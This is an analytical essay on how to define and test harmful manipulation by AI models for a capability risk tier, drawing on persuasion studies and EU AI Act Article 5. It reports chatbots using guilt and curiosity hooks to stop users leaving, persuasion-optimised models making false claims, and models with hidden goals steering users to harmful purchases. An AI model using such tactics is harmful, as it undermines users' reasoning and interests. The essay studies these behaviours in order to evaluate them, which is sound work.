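Sunstein's approach still suits a risk tier better than trying to define the essence of manipulation, because a tier doesn't have to settle everyday cases such as whether wearing a suit to an interview is manipulative. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the specific feature of an influence that people object to. Shlomo Cohen goes further and treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them necessary, with no sharp line between manipulative and other influence. Even if he is right, a developer has to draw a line somewhere. It can do so by naming observable features and explaining why it chose them.

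### From a definition to cues in a transcript

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, many of whom work at Google DeepMind, made the most detailed attempt to name such features in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They call a model's output manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Because the output only has to be likely to have these effects, it counts as manipulative even if the reader ignores it, and an assessor can judge the text without evidence that it harmed anyone.

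The definition covers process harm, the wrong of undermining someone's reasoning, but not outcome harm. Rational persuasion can lead to harm without manipulating anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

One paper identifies six mechanisms of persuasion, based on a literature review and workshops with academics. It lists the model features that contribute to each mechanism and ranks the mechanisms by their risk of process harm.

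| Mechanism | Examples of features | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human; false claims of expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, guilt, threats, making people doubt their sense of reality | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I" and "me"; simulating feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | Intermediate |
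| Alteration of choice environment | Setting defaults, framing, cherry-picking facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering details about the user; adapting to views or mood | Lower |

The full list has 37 features, five of which apply only to robots or avatars. An assessor can look for most of the others in a transcript, which is much easier than looking for bypassed reason. But these features make a model persuasive, and many of them are innocent. A polite chatbot that says "I" and remembers its user's name has three of them without manipulating anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues describe personalising a rational argument as harmless to the process, and say that their ranking "is not an exact science".

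Even the top two rows need to be applied with care. One of the manipulative strategies is pressure to conform, which includes statements about what most other people do. But if a patient asks whether others usually take a certain drug, a truthful answer informs the patient without manipulating them. Conversations also rarely consist only of persuasion or only of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming the client about her body. A single label for the whole session would hide that difference, so it makes more sense for assessors to label individual passages.

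Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, built an evaluation on this framework. They use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably because they consider undermining someone's reasoning to be always a harm in itself. A tier that also requires people to be led against their own interests is narrower than their definition. Their definition also requires the manipulator to "deliberately" get round or weaken the target's capacity to reason, which matters when the manipulator is software.

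### Whether a model has to intend it

If manipulation has to be deliberate, an assessor must decide whose intent counts. In Ruth's case, the bank intended the sale and the secrecy, but it may not have intended the false deadline, which the chatbot could have produced because its training made such lines more likely. A fraudster who orders a model to invent deadlines intends all of the manipulation. At the other extreme, a company may train a model only to please its users, without anyone involved wanting to manipulate people.

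Carroll and colleagues focus on manipulation that designers do not intend, and describe several ways it could arise. Language models learn from text written by people, some of which is manipulative. If a model is also trained on human approval, and raters tend to approve of answers that sound authoritative, it will learn to sound authoritative even when it is wrong. Similarly, a video service that maximises viewing time may learn to steer people into a long series that they finish only because they have already spent so many hours on it.

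Carroll and colleagues use four concepts to describe such cases. A system has an incentive to manipulate if manipulating people would increase its reward during training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about whether the system has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They regard the fourth concept, harm, as the most politically contentious, because someone has to decide which changes in a person are bad.

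They also explain the problem with requiring each of these in a definition. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since a model may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, because an untrained system could in principle produce manipulative output by chance. A definition that requires covertness must specify what people are unaware of, which might be the system's goal, its training or the fact that it is operating at all. Intent has no agreed measure. One proposal treats an action as intended if the system had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the system's own picture of the world and goals. Those are hard to identify in a language model. But without some notion of intent, a single accident during training would count as manipulation.

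A weaker requirement is that the influence be "non-accidental", which an assessor can test without knowing what happens inside the model. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* uses this category, which is meant to fit recommender systems and generative AI. The assessor changes the system's goal and checks whether the cue changes too. Suppose Ruth's chatbot mentions a false deadline in 40 of 100 conversations when told to sell the fund, and in none when told only to explain how funds work. The false deadline is then not an accident. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a similar approach to the word "purposefully" in the Act's ban on manipulative techniques. It adopts Carroll and colleagues' notion of intent, under which a system could act purposefully without reasoning as a human does.

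Akbulut and colleagues partly separate the instructor's aim from the model's own tendencies. In one version of their experiment, they give the model a covert goal and tell it to use specific manipulative cues. In another, they give it the covert goal but don't tell it to use the cues, and they forbid it to invent misinformation or deceive. The cues the model uses in the first version show what a malicious instructor could obtain, while those in the second come closer to showing the tendencies it acquired in training. The separation is incomplete because giving the model a covert goal already pushes it towards secrecy. Adding a version with an openly stated goal would show how much of the behaviour comes from that push.

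A tier based on capability should not depend on the instructor's intent. The same model will serve honest and dishonest customers, and the tier has to describe what the model can do for any of them. Intent matters when deciding who is to blame for Ruth's losses, or whether to ban a user or retrain the model.

### Many claims, some of them false

The largest experiment on what makes conversational AI persuasive is a difficult case for all of these accounts, because the most effective method looked like rational argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of 76,977 UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 language models, then rated the statements again. The models argued for a set position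 on one of 707 issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the studies measured persuasion as the difference between the groups' final ratings.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Others called for storytelling, recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, or deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw out people's own experiences. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral recasting and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

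The researchers then counted the claims that a fact-checker could test. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models whose developers had done the final training. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

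The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive, which weakens the resemblance to good argument. An AI system with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

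Training for persuasion had a similar effect on openly available models, including a small one and a very large one. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and sent that reply. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Replies were chosen for persuasiveness, and they became somewhat less accurate even though nobody had asked for false claims. This is the kind of unintended pattern that Carroll and colleagues describe. In the conditions estimated to be most persuasive overall, models made 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

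The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model told simply to use information. This is weak evidence, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Their comparison across all the conditions is more informative. After they controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore seems to be more a by-product of making so many claims than the reason those claims persuaded people.

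Such a flood of claims is not manipulative just because it is large. Twenty-five claims in nine minutes is about one every 22 seconds, and few people can examine evidence at that rate. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that arguments in language the audience can't follow are manipulation "masked as rational persuasion", and one could say the same of arguments that come too fast. But the text of a chat stays on the screen, so the reader can stop and look something up. A water engineer who answered a worried resident with 25 true and relevant facts would be tiresome but not manipulative. A high number of claims is only a reason to inspect a transcript more closely.

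The false claims are a stronger reason, provided the assessor can tell manipulation from error. The assessor can test this by asking the same model the same factual question in a fresh conversation where it has no one to persuade. If it gives the right answer there and the wrong one while arguing, its goal has affected what it presents as fact. If it is wrong both times, it is probably just mistaken, like the nurse with the outdated dosage. GPT-4o's fall from 78% to 62% suggests that the instruction to pile up facts caused some of the errors. It doesn't show whether those errors were manipulation or mistakes, because a model that needs 25 facts may run out of well-known ones and start using ones it would get wrong even with no one to persuade.

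A flood of claims that fails this test is manipulative in its means even if the false claims changed nobody's mind. Measuring how much they contributed to the effect requires a comparison that Hackenburg and colleagues did not include, with a model that may use only claims a checker has verified. If that model persuaded people just as well, its effect would come from information, and a developer could remove the false claims from the original model without making it less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, at changing attitudes. That result alone can't show whether the AI was manipulative, because it could have used better arguments than the debaters or more manipulative methods.

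### A true but one-sided case

A model can also manipulate people by saying only true things. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who keeps a friend from boarding a plane by describing real recent crashes, which leaves the friend with a false impression of how dangerous flying is. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among their features for similar reasons.

Yet one-sidedness alone can't be the test. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, the control group had no AI conversation but read cards that also favoured one side, so the researchers included one-sided material in the baseline. Party leaflets and advertisements are one-sided too, and readers allow for it because they know who is speaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exaggeration probably works best on people who think they are getting objective advice.

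That is what went wrong for Ruth. If the bank had introduced the chatbot as the fund's salesman, she could have guessed that it would mention the good year and skip the bad one. Because it posed as an adviser, she had no reason to ask about bad years. An assessor can check whether the model's apparent role would lead a reasonable person to expect balance, and whether the omitted fact would have mattered to the decision. The assessor can also ask the model directly whether the fund has had bad years. An honest advocate would admit the loss, so a model that changes the subject is concealing it.

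### Criteria for the means of influence

Several conditions are too strict to be requirements for manipulation. Requiring influence to bypass reason completely would exclude almost everything a chatbot can do with words. Requiring secrecy would exclude guilt trips and nagging, though a hidden aim is still good evidence of manipulation. Intent in the human sense can't be measured in a model, and requiring it would exclude patterns that training produced without anyone planning them. Other features, including emotional language, friendliness, personalisation, a large number of claims and persuasive success, are too common to show manipulation on their own. A tier for harmful manipulation should include harm to the person, but as a separate element, because honest advice can also lead to harm.

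Any one of three kinds of conduct should be enough to count a passage as manipulative. The first is a false or misleading statement that the same model gets right when it isn't trying to persuade anyone. The second is posing as neutral while pursuing a goal and leaving out facts that would matter to the decision. The third is pressure that does not come from the merits of the choice, such as fear, guilt or urgency that the facts don't justify, or repeating a request after a refusal without offering a new reason. Frightening pictures of the harm smoking does are not manipulative, because the danger is real, but a chatbot that nags a user after a refusal is manipulative even if it hides nothing and tells no lies.

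Assessors will disagree most about the third criterion because they have to judge how much fear or guilt a situation deserves, so several people should rate each passage independently. Under all three criteria, a model should be placed in the tier only if the conduct also recurs across conversations and becomes more frequent when the model has a goal to pursue.

These criteria leave out one form of influence that some philosophers would count as manipulative. Patients will probably consent to an operation more often if the surgeon says that 90% survive it than if she says that 10% die. Both statements are true, she has no hidden stake and applies no pressure, and she has to phrase the figure somehow. If choosing the first wording is manipulative, it is because she knows how patients tend to misjudge such figures and uses that tendency to get the answer she wants.

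## What counts as exploiting a cognitive vulnerability

A tier that refers to cognitive vulnerabilities has to specify which cases count. A surgeon who quotes the survival rate instead of the death rate relies on a bias that nearly everyone has. Other weaknesses affect fewer people. A recently widowed man may sign whatever the funeral director gives him, and a woman with dementia may give her bank details to anyone who sounds kind.

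Biases are permanent and nearly universal. For example, people tend to stick with whichever option is preselected and to want something more when they hear that few are left. Grief, panic and exhaustion are states that can affect almost anyone but usually pass. Old age, illness, debt and isolation are circumstances that tend to last and affect only part of the population. The boundaries between these categories are loose. Loneliness may last an evening or a decade, and someone who has been in debt for years may panic only when a letter from the bailiffs arrives.

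These differences affect how an evaluator can test a model. The evaluator can study a universal bias with any group of volunteers. For a lasting circumstance, the evaluator has to recruit people who are in it and compare them with people who are not. Passing states are the hardest to study, because someone panicking about a bill may be calm by the time the study starts.

### Why using a bias is not enough

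A shop that charges €9.99 instead of €10 uses a bias. So does a hotel website that truthfully says only two rooms are left, or a charity that shows one hungry child instead of the statistics for a famine. A tier that covered any use of a bias would include every model able to write such things, so it would not help a developer decide which models need safeguards. It would also include a model that taught history well, since good teachers choose vivid examples to make facts memorable.

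EU lawmakers tried to avoid this result in the AI Act. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) states that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not harmful manipulation in themselves. The February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* apply this to AI-personalised advertisements, as long as they don't use manipulative techniques that subvert people's autonomy or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The exception is somewhat circular, because the Commission also describes manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases. Ordinary advertising stays lawful mainly because it rarely has a strong enough effect or does enough harm to be prohibited.

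Consumer law has dealt with the same problem for longer. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that could lead consumers to make purchases or other transactional decisions they would not otherwise have made. Authorities judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, someone "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A claim that would fool only an unusually careless buyer is therefore normally allowed.

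The EU's Court of Justice accepted in a 2024 case, *Compass Banca*, that biases may impair this average consumer's decisions. It has also held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's choice, which is close to the surgeon's case. An authority judges how a typical person would react, and doesn't have to prove that some percentage of buyers would have been misled. Two evaluators testing a model could easily imagine different typical people, so they would need to replace this judgement with a measurement.

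The average consumer is also a poor standard for judging a model that adapts each conversation to one person. For AI systems that affect a group, the European Commission asks authorities to consider the average individual within the targeted group. They would judge a scam aimed at 80-year-olds by its likely effect on an average 80-year-old, even if it wouldn't fool most 40-year-olds. When the influence is highly personalised, authorities may consider specific individuals instead.

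### Article 5 of the AI Act, element by element

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned two kinds of harmful influence since February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than double the maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models. Because the penalties are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

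The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), applies only to AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission considers that nobody has to intend the manipulation, although "purposefully" seems to require intent. The ban also covers manipulation that a system learned in training. The Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

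The technique must also distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The Commission explains that an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. The impairment must be substantial and cause people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, although an authority can act before anyone has done so if the effect is likely enough.

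Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission gives more weight to harm that is severe, lasting, irreversible or widespread, or that affects especially vulnerable people.

All of these conditions have to hold, so the ban is much narrower than the everyday idea of manipulation. The chatbot that sold Ruth her bank's fund probably meets all but the last. The false deadline was deceptive, Ruth could not make an informed decision without knowing about the fund's bad year, and she would probably have left her savings alone if she had known. But if a serious loss was never likely, the bank manipulated her without breaking the ban.

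Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It does not require the system to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission considers these people already less able to make one. It does still require significant harm. The Commission's examples include a toy that gives a child praise and digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans.

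The Commission also describes what it does not regard as exploitation. An app that disabled people can't use does not exploit their disability. A system with an unintended bias against poor people does not automatically exploit their poverty. The ban does not cover targeting people by phone model, even though richer people may own better phones. It can cover targeting them by postcode if the postcode closely tracks a protected characteristic.

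A "specific social or economic situation" means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty or a religious minority. It can be temporary, as with unemployment, heavy debt or migration status. The Commission excludes loneliness, the most important exclusion for chatbots, because anyone may experience it. Grief and panic would probably be excluded for the same reason. A system that exploits loneliness could still breach Article 5(1)(a), but the authority would have to prove that the system impaired an informed decision.

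BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisation produced with a law clinic at Sciences Po, found Article 5 hard to apply to companion chatbots, partly because it is unclear which practices the article covers and partly because the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. The Commission formally includes psychological harm and gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. But it also concedes that such harm builds up over time and is difficult to measure, so the obstacle may be proving the harm more than the wording of the requirement.

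### Which parts describe a model

Article 5 applies to products and their uses, whereas a capability tier has to describe what a model could do before anyone knows who will use it. The two overlap somewhat, because the European Commission expects providers to build in safeguards as far as feasible and not to release a general-purpose system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a prohibited way. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a guidance page for customers, forbids them to use the company's services to exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Such a rule limits what honest customers do with a model but doesn't show what the model could do for a customer who ignored it.

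Most of the elements have a part that an evaluator can measure in a model and a part that depends on the use.

| Element of Article 5 | What an evaluator can measure | What depends on the use |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Manipulative passages in transcripts, and whether they become more common when the model has a goal | Whether a company designed its product around the technique, and what precautions it took |
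| Impaired informed decision | Whether people know the main risks and alternatives after talking to the model | What else the company told them |
| Decision not otherwise taken | The difference in choices from a comparison group | Who the customers are and what other influences they meet |
| Vulnerable group | Whether the model affects people with the vulnerability more than others | Whether a company targets them |
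| Significant harm | Small substitutes, such as a choice that costs participants a little money | How much real people lose, and for how long |

Most persuasion studies measure only how far people's opinions moved, so the second row is easy to overlook. After a conversation like Ruth's, an evaluator could ask each participant whether the fund had lost money in the past two years, and compare the answers with those of people who had read a plain fact sheet. If the participants who talked to the model were more willing to invest and knew less about the risk, the evaluator would have direct evidence of an impaired decision.

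The risk tier should add lonely and recently bereaved people to the Act's list of vulnerable groups. The Act can fairly leave them out because a ban with a fine of 7% of turnover needs groups that a company can identify in advance. A tier only has to trigger safeguards, and an evaluator can identify lonely or bereaved participants with a questionnaire. Leaving them out would make little sense for chatbots that companies sell as friends.

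### Evidence that models use vulnerabilities

The best evidence comes from how chatbots reply when people try to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 200 chats on each of six companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of support. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used tactics to keep the user talking, such as guilt, a hint of something interesting or a refusal to let the user go. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, gave no such replies, so companion chatbots evidently don't need these tactics.

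No real user took part in that audit, and people who have talked to a chatbot for months might get different replies. But real users do say goodbye, which is the signal these replies respond to. In three sets of conversations involving other people and chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a goodbye. The share rose with the number of messages, so the most engaged users are the most likely to encounter the tactic.

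De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on 1,161 US adults, who chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. Those who got a friendly farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity explained much of this effect, while enjoyment and guilt explained none. Even a reply in which Jessie grabbed the user by the arm and refused to let go drew 1.59 messages, though some were complaints. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

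These experiments show that a chatbot can use common habits such as curiosity and politeness to delay people. They are much weaker evidence that it can exploit vulnerabilities only some people have. None was designed to compare lonely users with others. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect didn't depend on a long acquaintance. The researchers also scripted the replies, which leaves open whether a model could choose the right one for each person. An extra 80 seconds is hardly significant harm, although the delays could add up for someone who tries to log off every night.

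To target a vulnerability, a model would have to both recognise it and use it. In earlier work that De Freitas and colleagues cite, a small percentage of companion-app users disclosed mental health crises, and the chatbots often gave inadequate or even harmful answers. A chatbot that doesn't recognise a crisis fails the user but doesn't exploit the crisis. An evaluator could distinguish this kind of failure from exploitation by running the same sales conversation twice, with the simulated customer mentioning in only one version that her husband has just died. A model that suggests she wait a month before deciding has responded to her grief without exploiting it, but one that tells her that her husband would have wanted her to buy has used her grief to sell.

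A model might learn to exploit a cognitive vulnerability without being instructed to. If lonely users approve of clinging replies and other users don't, a model trained on user approval could learn to give such replies only to lonely users, even if it was never given a definition of loneliness.

Studies of personalised messages give conflicting evidence on whether models can fit their methods to the person. Akbulut and colleagues report that Matz and colleagues (2024) found messages that generative AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small benefit. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the results may differ partly because the studies defined and carried out personalisation differently.

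Neither result would settle whether models exploit vulnerabilities. Matching a message to an outgoing person's tastes may not exploit any weakness. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If tailoring moved 4% of participants by an extra 10 points and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by only 0.4 points. Most researchers would call that negligible, but a fraudster could benefit from identifying the 4%.

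### Telling people about the technique

One way to test for exploitation is to tell some participants about the technique in advance and check whether it still works. In Ruth's case, one group would get the sales pitch with the false deadline, and another would get the same pitch after being told that the assistant invents deadlines. If the second group invested much less often, the deadline had worked only because people didn't know it was a trick. A sound argument should remain about as persuasive after people learn how it works, because the reasons it gives still apply.

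The warning might also make people distrust everything the assistant writes, even what is true. To account for this, the evaluator needs two more groups who get an honest pitch, one with a similarly stern warning and one without. If the warning makes the honest pitch less persuasive, that drop reflects general suspicion. Only a larger drop for the manipulative pitch counts as evidence against the technique.

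A technique that still works after disclosure can be harmful, since nagging can work on people who know what is happening. The European Commission likewise applies Article 5(1)(a) to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. A large drop in effectiveness after disclosure is therefore evidence of exploitation, but the absence of a drop does not rule it out. The test is also least reliable for some of the people whom Article 5(1)(b) protects, since a young child may not understand the notice and someone with dementia may forget it.

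### Comparing vulnerable people with others

A second test compares the model's effect on people with a particular vulnerability with its effect on people without it. Suppose a chatbot is selling membership of an expensive social club, and the evaluator uses a questionnaire to divide participants into lonely people and others. Within each group, some participants talk to a version that may use any tactic, some talk to a version limited to accurate information and relevant reasons, and some talk about cooking, as a control. Everyone then rates from 0 to 100 how likely they are to join. The table gives invented results as points above the control group.

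| Participants | Plain argument | Any tactic | Added by the tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Others | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The tactics add 16 points for lonely people (24 − 8) and 2 for the others (10 − 8). Those 2 points are the tactics' effect on people in general, perhaps through biases everyone shares. Subtracting them leaves 14 points that the evaluator can attribute to the vulnerability.

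The plain argument is necessary because vulnerable people sometimes have better reasons to be persuaded. Lonely people may want to join a social club more than others do, and an honest description might move them by 20 points. If the total effect were 24 points, the tactics would add only 4. Subtracting the 2 points that the tactics add for people in general would leave 2 for the vulnerability. An evaluator who looked only at the total would treat both models alike, even though the second model's effect came mostly from describing something lonely people wanted.

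Small groups make the estimate much less certain. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each of the four conversation groups in the table has 500 people, the standard error of the 14-point estimate is the square root of (4 × 25²/500), or about 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 10 to 18 points. If the two groups of lonely people had only 50 members each, the interval would run from about 4 to 24 points. Studies of rare vulnerabilities therefore need to specifically recruit people who have them, because a general sample will contain too few.

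The evaluator also has to define the vulnerability before seeing the results, because anyone who searches a large study for a subgroup with a large effect will probably find one by chance. The groups should be similar in other respects. Lonely participants may also be older or poorer than the others, and the 14 points could then partly reflect age or money. Because it would be wrong to cause serious harm in an experiment, a real study would have to use a low-stakes imitation of the club and explain the attempted manipulation to participants afterwards.

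This comparison would not detect a model that could manipulate everyone equally well. If the tactics moved both lonely people and everyone else from 8 points to 24, the result would be zero, even though the model had added 16 points for both groups. A tier that required a larger effect on vulnerable people would therefore exclude that model.

Exploiting a vulnerability should therefore be one way to meet the tier, but not a requirement. When a model uses a bias that nearly everyone has, the evaluator should look for falsehood, false neutrality or unjustified pressure, as with any other influence. Neither the surgeon's choice of wording nor the €9.99 price would count on its own. When a model affects people in a particular state or circumstance clearly more than it affects others, and more than plain argument affects those same people, a smaller average effect should be enough to raise concern,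 because the average understates the effect on them.

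## When a person has been led to act against their own interests

Harmful manipulation has two parts: a model bypasses someone's reasoning, and that person acts, or is likely to act, against their own interests. Either part can occur without the other. If a chatbot plays on a lonely man's feelings until he joins an expensive social club, where he makes three close friends, it has manipulated him, but he is probably better off. Another man might join after reading an honest description and end up worse off because the fee leaves him unable to pay his rent. To judge whether an action is against someone's interests, an evaluator needs a standard for what those interests are. OpenAI's old phrase "natural interest" relied on such a standard without defining it.

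### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can hurt someone. One is process harm, the wrong of undermining someone's reasoning, which occurs even when the attempt fails because manipulation doesn't respect the person's right to think a decision through. They call this harm "pro tanto", meaning it always counts against the act but something else may outweigh it. A doctor who lies to get a delirious patient into an ambulance does process harm, though few people would blame her.

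For outcome harm to occur, the manipulation must also change what the person believes or does, and the change must be against their self-interest. Akbulut and colleagues cite the philosopher Anne Barnhill (2014) for the self-interest condition. Without it, any successful trick would count as outcome harm, even a lie that gets someone to their own surprise party.

A person's interests should include their aims for other people. Suppose a travel company's chatbot tricks a father into spending his daughter's university savings on a cruise. He enjoys the cruise, but he has acted against what he cares about most. The condition would miss this case if it counted only his own comfort or wealth.

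Akbulut and colleagues measure outcome harm only indirectly, by recording how far people's beliefs and behaviour change. A changed belief may leave someone better or worse off. They don't measure serious harm, partly on ethical grounds, because an experiment that met the AI Act's condition of significant harm would have to injure its volunteers. They also say that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Experiments can still measure small losses directly if the researchers have a standard for what counts as a loss.

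### Goals the person stated beforehand

The simplest way to judge whether a person acted against their own interests is to compare what they did with what they said they wanted. If a customer tells a chatbot that she needs her money in March and it sells her a five-year bond, an evaluator can see that the purchase went against her interests without a general theory of what is good for people.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to shopping. Participants played a customer with written needs and a budget who wanted a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or a website for buying clothes. One of the four options met the needs within the budget. Another was a nonexistent product with few or no reviews and an unusually low price. A third exceeded both the needs and the budget, and the fourth was cheap at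 first but required a subscription that eventually pushed the total over budget.

Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, then rated them again. A neutral version of the model tried to help the user. A manipulative version had a hidden goal and a scoring system that gave 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

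People moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with the manipulative version. Sabour and colleagues give two figures for the neutral version, 35.8% in their abstract and 28.3% in their results, so the hidden goal raised the rate by either 26.5 or 33.1 percentage points. Adding the list of tactics did not increase harmful choices. People also moved to the best option much less often with the manipulative version (5.3% of cases) than with the neutral one (31.7%).

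Other participants faced emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Harmful shifts rose from 12.8% with the neutral version to 42.3% with the manipulative one. Sabour and colleagues judged these choices by psychological research that links active coping with better mental health, rather than by stated goals, and counted withdrawing, venting and self-blame as harmful. But that research describes what helps people in general, and someone whose friend has repeatedly betrayed them may be right to withdraw. The emotional result is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the financial one, although the gap between the two versions is about as large.

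The study was also small, with 233 people in six groups, and the participants lost nothing by choosing badly. Their stated needs were those of an imaginary customer, so the results may not carry over to people spending their own money.

A person's stated goals are the wrong measure of their interests when those goals rest on a mistake. Suppose a father asks for the cheapest car seat for his baby, and the model truthfully tells him that the cheapest one failed its crash tests. He buys a safer seat for €60 more than he meant to spend. Measured against his stated budget, the model has harmed him, although he would probably be grateful for the information.

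### What an informed person would choose

The evaluator could instead ask what the father would have chosen if he had known the relevant facts. He would have bought the safer seat, so by this standard the model helped him. The standard works best when the choice depends on a few undisputed facts. An evaluator can then estimate the informed choice by giving a separate group a plain fact sheet, and compare that group's choices with those of people who talked to the model.

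Information doesn't help everyone, however. A gambler may know how much the average player loses and still let a betting company's chatbot flatter him into staking his rent. If he would have done the same after reading a fact sheet, this doesn't count as harm under the standard. Harm from guilt and nagging can go uncounted for the same reason, because both can wear down people who know all the facts.

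The meaning of "informed" is also unclear for larger decisions. Nobody can write a fact sheet that tells a couple what having a child would be like for them, and whoever chose the facts would influence the answer.

### What people say afterwards

Asking people for their own later judgement means no outsider has to guess what they would have wanted. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such judgements in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer service, and some of the researchers work at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations that passed an initial screening, so the researchers did not have to read private messages.

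Sharma and colleagues define harm by the user's own values. A conversation disempowers people to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less truly their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Whether or not the project should go ahead, a model could disempower this person by passing off a forest full of endangered species as scrubland, or scrubland as a precious forest.

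A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018%, or about 270, users appeared to have acted against their own values.

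The second group includes the cases that best support relying on a person's later judgement. Users sent partners, relatives and people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The sender could judge whether a message to an ex-partner was a mistake, which an outsider could hardly do.

Most users in the first group expressed no regret. Some had come to believe that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. They ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and lost money, and most still held these beliefs. People are less likely to complain the more completely a model has misled them, so an evaluator who relied on regret would count someone who regretted an awkward text as harmed but miss someone who broke with their family over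 an imaginary plot.

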